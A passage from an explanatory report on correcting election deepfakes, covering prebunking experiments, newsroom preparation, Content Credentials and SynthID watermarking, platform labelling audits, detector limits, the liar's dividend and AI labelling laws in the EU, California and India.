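Results also vary by place. Jigsaw's 2022 prebunking videos about Ukrainian refugees worked in Poland but had little or no effect in Slovakia, possibly because Jigsaw dubbed the Slovak versions instead of making them locally. In controlled experiments with more than 11,000 people, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues found that the effects of prebunking texts and videos could last a month, while those of games faded sooner. Reminders helped people remember the lesson.

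These lessons would do little against the hospital clip, in which a calm voice promises a building plot without using emotional language. Being able to spot a manipulative headline doesn't help anyone hear that a voice is cloned. The experiments also mostly tested whether people could recognize manipulation, and did not measure votes.

Warnings about particular claims are closer to what an election office needs. Mitchell Linegar, Betsy Sinclair and colleagues used a language model to write short prebunking articles on common American election rumours. In their experiment with 4,293 registered voters, the articles reduced belief in the rumours. The effect lasted at least a week among supporters of both parties, which is long enough for a warning issued on the Monday before a weekend vote. In experiments in the United States and Brazil, John Carey, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues also found that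 explaining how officials protect elections reduced belief in fraud. The facts seemed to produce the effect, since adding a warning that people might meet false claims did not make the message more effective.

Early warnings did less well in the experiment on when to correct headlines, where tags shown before the headlines made almost no difference a week later. But those tags said only "true" or "false", with no explanation for readers to remember.

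An advance warning can reach people who will never see the correction. In the bribery experiment, a general reminder that deepfakes exist cut the share who judged the official guilty by 24 points, while a warning about the particular video cut it by 39. The article on the hospital clip reached 30,000 listeners and changed about 12,000 minds. A general reminder with the same 24-point effect would have matched that if it had reached 50,000 of the 200,000 listeners before they heard the clip. Participants read the reminder just before watching, though, so one that voters saw days earlier would need to reach more people. A reminder could also make voters doubt a genuine recording.

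### What to prepare

A specific warning avoids that drawback when the lie is predictable. Chequeado found that AI fakes in Argentina's 2025 campaign typically announced a false change of candidate or endorsement. The fake Irish bulletin also announced a false change of candidate, and said the election was cancelled. After the legal deadline for withdrawals, an election office can say: "No candidate can now leave the ballot. Voting will take place on Friday. If a video tells you otherwise, check this page." The wording has to match the law. Jim Gavin's name stayed on the Irish ballot after he stopped campaigning, so "no candidate has stopped campaigning" would have been false.

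Three preparations would shorten the stages before a correction appears:

- **A known channel.** The candidate and the election office each tell voters early on where any real announcement will appear. Macri could deny his fake to a large following, but a first-time candidate may need weeks to build one.
- **Agreed newsroom contacts.** Reporters need a night number for the campaign, another for the election office, and an audio specialist who has agreed to be on call. AFP's check of the Šimečka recording in Slovakia took more than six hours.
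- **Proof of candidacy.** The office keeps an up-to-date public list of candidates, showing when it last changed. If it lets automated visitors read the page, AI note writers can cite it too.

If the lie posted at 20:00 were a false claim that a candidate had withdrawn, a supporter could alert the reporter at 21:30, the reporter could check the list, and an editor could publish a prepared article at 21:45. The correction lag would fall from five and a quarter hours to one and three-quarters, and by the same model the correction could prevent about 38 per cent of later sharing instead of 26. A warning that officials publish before a silence period begins would also remain available during it.

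In 2020, the US federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, ran a website called Rumor Control to correct false claims about the election. According to DiResta, it answered viral claims quickly because the agency was in touch with local officials and had staff free to write explanations. President Trump fired the agency's director, Chris Krebs, by tweet after the vote, so a correction channel that depends on one government may not last if that government's leader rejects the election result.

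Preparation helps less as the lie becomes harder to predict.

| Late claim | What can be ready | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate has withdrawn, or polling day has moved | The list, the date and a finished statement | Noticing the claim |
| Officials destroyed ballots, or dead people voted | An explanation of how officials handle and check ballots | Finding out what happened in this place |
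| A private recording shows a candidate making a corrupt promise | Voice samples, a diary and an expert on call | Nearly all the checking |
| A genuine document leaks late | Contacts who can authenticate it | Deciding whether it is real |

DiResta says she can predict the second kind because the same stories about dead voters, discarded ballots and suspicious machines return every election cycle in new locations. But some incidents turn out to be real, so an office that dismisses them all in advance will eventually be wrong.

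The candidate in the hospital clip could not have issued a useful denial a week earlier. Nobody could have guessed that particular lie, and announcing "I have not sold the hospital site" would have planted the suspicion. A vaguer warning that opponents may release a fake recording is easy to issue but just as easy to abuse, since a candidate who really made the promise and suspects that someone recorded it has the strongest reason to give one. When newsrooms agree contacts with a campaign, they can ask for a commitment in return, such as handing over the candidate's diary and phone records on the night a recording appears, covering the date it was supposedly made.

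## Can provenance standards make a late correction unnecessary?

A newsroom can prepare for a false withdrawal weeks ahead, but it can only check a private recording on the night it appears. Provenance standards could remove some of that work. A provenance standard is a technical rule for recording, in or alongside a file, where the file came from and how people changed it. If the hospital clip carried such a record, the platform could show "made with AI" under the first post at 20:00. Nobody would have to notice the clip, call an expert or write an article, and the correction lag would be zero.

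Companies use two main mechanisms, often together. Content Credentials attach a signed record to a file, and invisible watermarks hide a signal in the picture or sound itself.

### How Content Credentials work

Six companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began developing Content Credentials in 2021, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) now oversees the standard. Its hundreds of members include camera makers, news organisations, AI companies and social media platforms. A US Department of Defense paper from January 2025 described the standard as on a fast track to international recognition as ISO 22144.

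A camera, AI generator or editing program that supports the standard works like this:

1. It writes statements about the file, such as the camera model, the time, or the fact that an AI system generated the content.
2. It calculates a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that would come out completely different if anyone changed even one pixel, and adds it to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate shows who controls the key, for instance OpenAI or Nikon.
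4. If someone later edits the file in another program that supports the standard, that program adds a new record with its own hash and signature, and keeps the old one for reference.
5. Anyone who opens the file can use software to check the signature and recalculate the hash. If both match, the record belongs to this file and nobody has changed either of them since.

A valid provenance record proves who vouched for a file and that the file is intact, but not that the scene is real. Someone could photograph a deepfake on a screen with a camera that signs its images, and the photograph would carry a valid record of having come from a camera.

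The record is also easy to lose. Suppose a forger adds a stack of banknotes to a signed photograph of a candidate. If the old record is still attached, its hash no longer matches the image and the software reports a change. But if the forger deletes the record or takes a screenshot, the new file has no record, like most pictures online. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) note in *SynthID-Image* that people often strip this kind of data by accident and that removing it on purpose is trivial.

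### How invisible watermarks work

SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermarking system, marks AI-generated pictures after they are made. A neural network called the encoder slightly changes the pixels in a pattern people can't see, and a second network, the decoder, can later look for that pattern. The mark can also hold a short message, which could identify the model that made the picture. The audio version puts the signal into the sound's frequencies.

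Because a watermark is in the content itself, it can survive a screenshot or a new save. A stronger pattern survives more editing but is more likely to spoil the picture, and a longer message is harder to recover. Designers must also decide how many false alarms to accept. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, with one false alarm per 1,000 unmarked images, a version of SynthID that Google offers to partners found 99.72 per cent of marked images under the harshest edits in Google's tests. The next best method found 83.37 per cent.

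An attacker may try to remove a watermark or forge one on a genuine picture. Gowal and colleagues say perfect security is impossible, so they tried to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. One defence is to limit how often people can use the detector, since an attacker could otherwise keep altering a picture until the detector stopped finding the mark. Google opened its detector to the public in October 2026 with daily limits and a ban on bulk checking. These restrictions also stop newsrooms from automatically checking every clip their readers send in.

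A detected watermark shows that AI was involved, but not how much. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says the watermark means Google's AI created or edited all or part of the file. If someone asked an AI tool to brighten a genuine photograph of a candidate taking an envelope, the brightened copy could carry the same mark as a fully AI-generated image.

### Where the hospital clip loses its marks

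Suppose the forger cloned the candidate's voice with a commercial tool that adds both kinds of mark. The table follows the clip from there.

| Step | Content Credentials | Invisible watermark |
|---|---|---|
| The forger trims the clip and adds café noise | Lost if the editing program doesn't support the standard | Survives light editing, but heavy processing can destroy it |
| The forger uploads the clip | The platform may delete the record | Compression weakens it |
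| The platform checks the clip | Finds nothing unless it looked before deleting the record | Finds it only with the right detector |
| The platform shows the clip | May show no label, or hide it in a description | May show no label, or hide it in a description |
| A listener saves the clip and sends it to a family chat | Any label stays behind | The mark travels with the clip, but nobody checks it |

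A forger can avoid provenance marks by using an open-source generator that adds none. Even tools from companies that support marking have had gaps. In late 2025, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo both put visible and hidden marks on their videos, according to The Star (2025). But The Washington Post found that the version of Sora for software developers added neither the visible logo nor Content Credentials, and that websites for removing the logo had appeared.

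The Post also tested uploads by making a video with Sora, confirming that it had Content Credentials and posting it to eight social platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube labeled the clip, calling it "altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to open and that didn't mention AI.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran larger tests with images and videos that its staff had made with AI.

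| Test | Posts | Correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 1 video on each of 8 platforms | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos, on the same five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 (14%) |

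In the Indicator audit of March 2026, whether an AI-made item was labelled depended on the tool that made it, the device that uploaded it and the platform. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, according to IPTC (2026), the body that sets technical standards for news media. But LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some Meta AI images that Instagram recognised. Meta's tool marked its images as AI-made in a different metadata field and didn't seem to add Content Credentials, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. Companies could fix mismatches like this fairly easily.

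Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that platforms sometimes use provenance data internally without displaying it.

These figures probably overstate how often platforms would label a malicious fake, because the testers used well-known tools and weren't trying to hide anything. They may also be out of date, since YouTube began adding AI labels automatically in May 2026. EMARKETER's *YouTube's automatic AI labels test creator, advertiser trust* warned that this could put inaccurate labels on videos with little or no AI content.

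Private messages are an even harder case for provenance standards. Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool* (2026) describes how someone could spread a synthetic voice message, supposedly from a county elections office, through private channels in immigrant communities. A label on a public platform would not reach those listeners.

### What a detector can tell a reporter

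Even if the platform shows no label, a reporter can check a clip for a watermark. Google's public detector accepts images, video and audio, and recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. More than 180 billion images and videos now carry Google's SynthID watermark, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026).

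If the hospital clip had a readable watermark, the reporter might find it by 21:35 instead of waiting until 00:30 for the audio specialist. The editor would still need 45 minutes, so the article would appear at 22:20. Under the model of lateness, that correction would prevent about 36 per cent of all sharing instead of 26. The lag would still be two hours and twenty minutes, because a person would have to notice the clip and decide to check it.

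In July 2026, a picture that seemed to show Senator Mitch McConnell in distress in a hospital bed went viral. McConnell had been in hospital and largely out of sight for weeks, so there was little public information to check the picture against. The fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it. The watermark had survived screenshots on Reddit and X, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* (2026).

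Most detectors only read their own company's marks, so a reporter who doesn't know where a clip came from may have to try several. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 companies whose tools generate images, video or audio. Seven had no public detector. Among the others, only one detector identified every test image from its own company's generator.

The EBU (2026), an association of public broadcasters, reviewed several detectors and found that Google's missed an AI image photographed on a screen. It also cited a Reuters analysis in which Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. Checking through a chatbot can add another error. Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking site, found that when users uploaded several files in one conversation, Google's Gemini kept repeating its result for the first. Google said on 16 July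 that it had fixed this. Before the fix, a reporter who uploaded a genuine recording for comparison and then the suspicious one could have received a false all-clear.

### Why a missing mark proves so little

Google's detector tells users that finding no watermark does not rule out AI. How much a clean result should reassure a reporter depends on how many fakes carry a readable mark. If a share *p* of suspicious clips are fake, a share *c* of those fakes have a readable mark, and the detector never flags a genuine clip, the chance that an unmarked clip is fake is:

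p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

Suppose half of the suspicious clips that reach a newsroom are fake.

| Share of fakes with a readable mark | Chance that an unmarked clip is fake |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 40% | 38% |
| 90% | 9% |

Probably few fakes made to swing a vote carry marks, since the forger has a reason to choose a tool that doesn't add them. If a check finds no marks on the hospital clip, that should therefore hardly change the reporter's mind, but a campaign or an anonymous account could post a screenshot of the result as proof that the recording is genuine.

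Marks on AI content also can't help with lies made without AI. Science Feedback (2026) estimated that AI-made items accounted for 24 per cent of the misinformation it identified on TikTok and 19 per cent on YouTube. The forged medical report about Guilherme Boulos in São Paulo could have passed any AI detector if the forger made it by hand.

### Signing real recordings

Another approach is to mark genuine footage. Ukraine's public broadcaster signs its journalism, and a Japanese broadcaster has used C2PA in production for a year, according to IPTC. PetaPixel's *YouTube's New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024) describes the "captured with a camera" notice that YouTube introduced that year. In May 2026 Google announced that Meta would start using C2PA data to tag Instagram pictures taken with a camera, The Verge reported.

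If nearly all genuine footage had signatures, an unsigned clip would be suspicious. In the example above, where half of the clips are fake, an unsigned clip would be 91 per cent likely to be fake if 90 per cent of genuine clips had a signature. If only 5 per cent did, the figure would be 51 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent the reporter started with. With so few genuine clips signed, treating unsigned clips as fake would mostly discredit real recordings by people with older phones.

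Signatures can still help in some cases long before that. A candidate can't sign a conversation that never took place, but a campaign can sign all its videos and tell voters early on to expect signatures. A fake withdrawal video like the one of Mauricio Macri would then lack a signature, although voters would notice only if the platform kept and displayed the signatures on real videos. If the hospital clip was said to come from a particular evening, a signed video of the candidate at a school meeting that night would give the reporter an alibi to check within minutes.

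A signature is more useful for confirming a real recording than for exposing a fake one. If the candidate had made the promise, and the source's phone had signed the audio, the newspaper could show that nobody had edited the file since the phone recorded it. The signature would also help if a judge ordered a Brazilian publisher to show that a recording was lawful. But the phone could have recorded a cloned voice from a loudspeaker, so the reporter would still want to know who was in the room.

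Sources may also have good reasons to delete the provenance record. A signature need not include the phone owner's name, but an employer might identify a whistleblower from the time and device details. A clip sent to the newspaper through a messaging app may have lost its record on the way, even if the source wanted to keep it.

### What labels do to belief

People who see a label usually understand what it means. Dilrukshi Gamage and Arosha Bandara found that labelling content as AI-generated effectively informed people that it was fake, The Washington Post reports. But the experiment with the fake bribery confession showed that knowing a video is a deepfake removes only part of its influence.

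Labeling content "AI-generated" also reduces belief in it less than labeling it "false". In two experiments that Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2024, 4,976 people in the United States and Britain judged headlines with different labels. The "AI-generated" label lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines by only a third as much as the "false" label did. It also lowered trust in true headlines and in human-written ones. AI can be used to make an honest campaign video as well as a smear, and viewers can't tell from the label which one they are watching.

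A weak label can do more good than a strong correction if many more people see it. Suppose a short AI label had a third of the effect of the specific warning in the bribery experiment, or 13 points. If all 200,000 people who heard the hospital clip saw the label, it would change about 26,000 minds, compared with 12,000 for the newspaper article. But if the platform had only a one-in-three chance of labeling the clip, roughly TikTok's rate in March 2026, the expected number would fall to about 8,700.

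Patchy labelling can also make unlabelled fakes more believable through the implied truth effect. In the 2020 paper that named the effect, Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and colleagues showed 5,271 people headlines with warnings on some of the false ones. Compared with a control group that saw no warnings, these people believed the headlines with warnings a little less and the false headlines without warnings more.

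How much this matters depends on the labelling rate. When a platform labels one fake in three and each label cuts belief by 13 points, the benefit disappears if belief in each of the other two rises by 6.5 points. At Instagram's rate of one in seven, a rise of just over 2 points for each of the other six would cancel it. Pennycook's team measured belief in headlines, so their results can't show whether belief in unlabelled deepfakes rises that much.

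In the same paper's second experiment, people decided which headlines they would consider sharing. Adding "verified" tags to some true headlines removed the implied truth effect, probably because a missing warning no longer looked like approval. A "captured with a camera" notice might do the same for video if it were common enough.

Labels don't necessarily stop a clip from spreading. In September 2026, an Instagram account posted an AI video in which the chief minister of Kerala, in southern India, danced with electricity workers during a power shortage. The account included an AI disclaimer and described the post as entertainment. The video passed five million views within hours and later ten million, according to Open Magazine's *Keralam chief minister VD Satheesan Never Danced* (2026). Such a video is harmless if viewers get the joke, but anyone can copy it and repost it without the disclaimer,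 as happened to the comedy video of Axel Kicillof in Argentina.

### The liar's dividend

Politicians can use the existence of deepfakes to dismiss genuine recordings, an advantage disinformation experts call the liar's dividend (Michigan Public, 2025). Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, who read about real political scandals and invented responses from the politicians. Falsely calling a story misinformation won politicians more support than apologising or saying nothing, but mainly when the evidence was a written report, and it largely failed against video.

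Those experiments predate today's video generators, and video may no longer be as convincing. In the bribery experiment, a mistaken deepfake warning weakened even the genuine video. The Quint's *AI Videos Spread Unchecked During State Elections, Defying Labelling Rules* (2026) cites a Georgia Tech study in which suggesting that content might be AI-generated reduced trust in accurate media.

Provenance tools can help expose a liar or help the liar mislead people. If a candidate falsely claims at 21:31 that a recording is fake, a newspaper can show the signed original. But the candidate's supporters could also run the genuine recording through an AI noise-removal tool, post the cleaned copy and invite reporters to test it. If the tool added a watermark, a detector would correctly identify the use of AI but mislead people about whether the candidate had said the words. A newsroom can guard against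 this by testing the earliest copy it can find and asking what the AI changed.

### Which labelling laws apply now

The European Union, California and India all have rules on marking or labelling AI content, as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Who must act | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Companies that provide AI generators | Put machine-readable marks in what their tools produce | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for systems already on the market |
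| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | People and organisations that use AI professionally | Label deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | AI generators with at least 1 million users | Offer a public detector | 2 August 2026 |
| California's platform rules | Large online platforms | Show users the provenance data in a file | 1 January 2027 |
| India's amended IT rules | Platforms | Label synthetic content and embed permanent identifiers | 20 February 2026 |

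Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act was due to apply to every system on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, in force since 27 July according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), delayed parts of the Act. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) confirms that systems already on sale before August had until 2 December to start marking. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

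A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, with separate parts for companies that make AI tools and those that use them. Six independent experts drafted it, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). By early August more than 180 organisations had signed. Indicator counted 82 signatories to the part for toolmakers, which includes a promise to build a detector.

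The marking duty is more useful on the eve of a vote because it falls on the toolmaker and works even if the forger wants to deceive. The duty to label a deepfake depends on the person who posts it. It can bind a campaign or an advertising agency, but the Act's definition of a user excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and nobody can fine an anonymous account before the polls open. Article 50 also doesn't require social media platforms to keep or display marks added by someone else's tool, and the audits found most of the losses on those platforms.

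From January, California will require large platforms to tell users when a file contains data showing that AI generated or altered it, and will forbid them from knowingly removing that data. India already requires platforms to label synthetic content, and its Election Commission has told parties to label their own. The Quint still found 19 AI videos about the state elections of early 2026 with no label from the poster or the platform, including several shared by official party accounts. Some of the videos may date from before India's platform rules took effect on 20 February, and a search for unlabelled videos can't show what share of all AI videos had labels.

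Outside California, whether a political advertisement in the United States must disclose its use of AI depends on the state. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) found that many of the AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterm campaign did not disclose their use of AI. Brazil banned AI content about candidates, even if labelled, in the last 72 hours before its vote.
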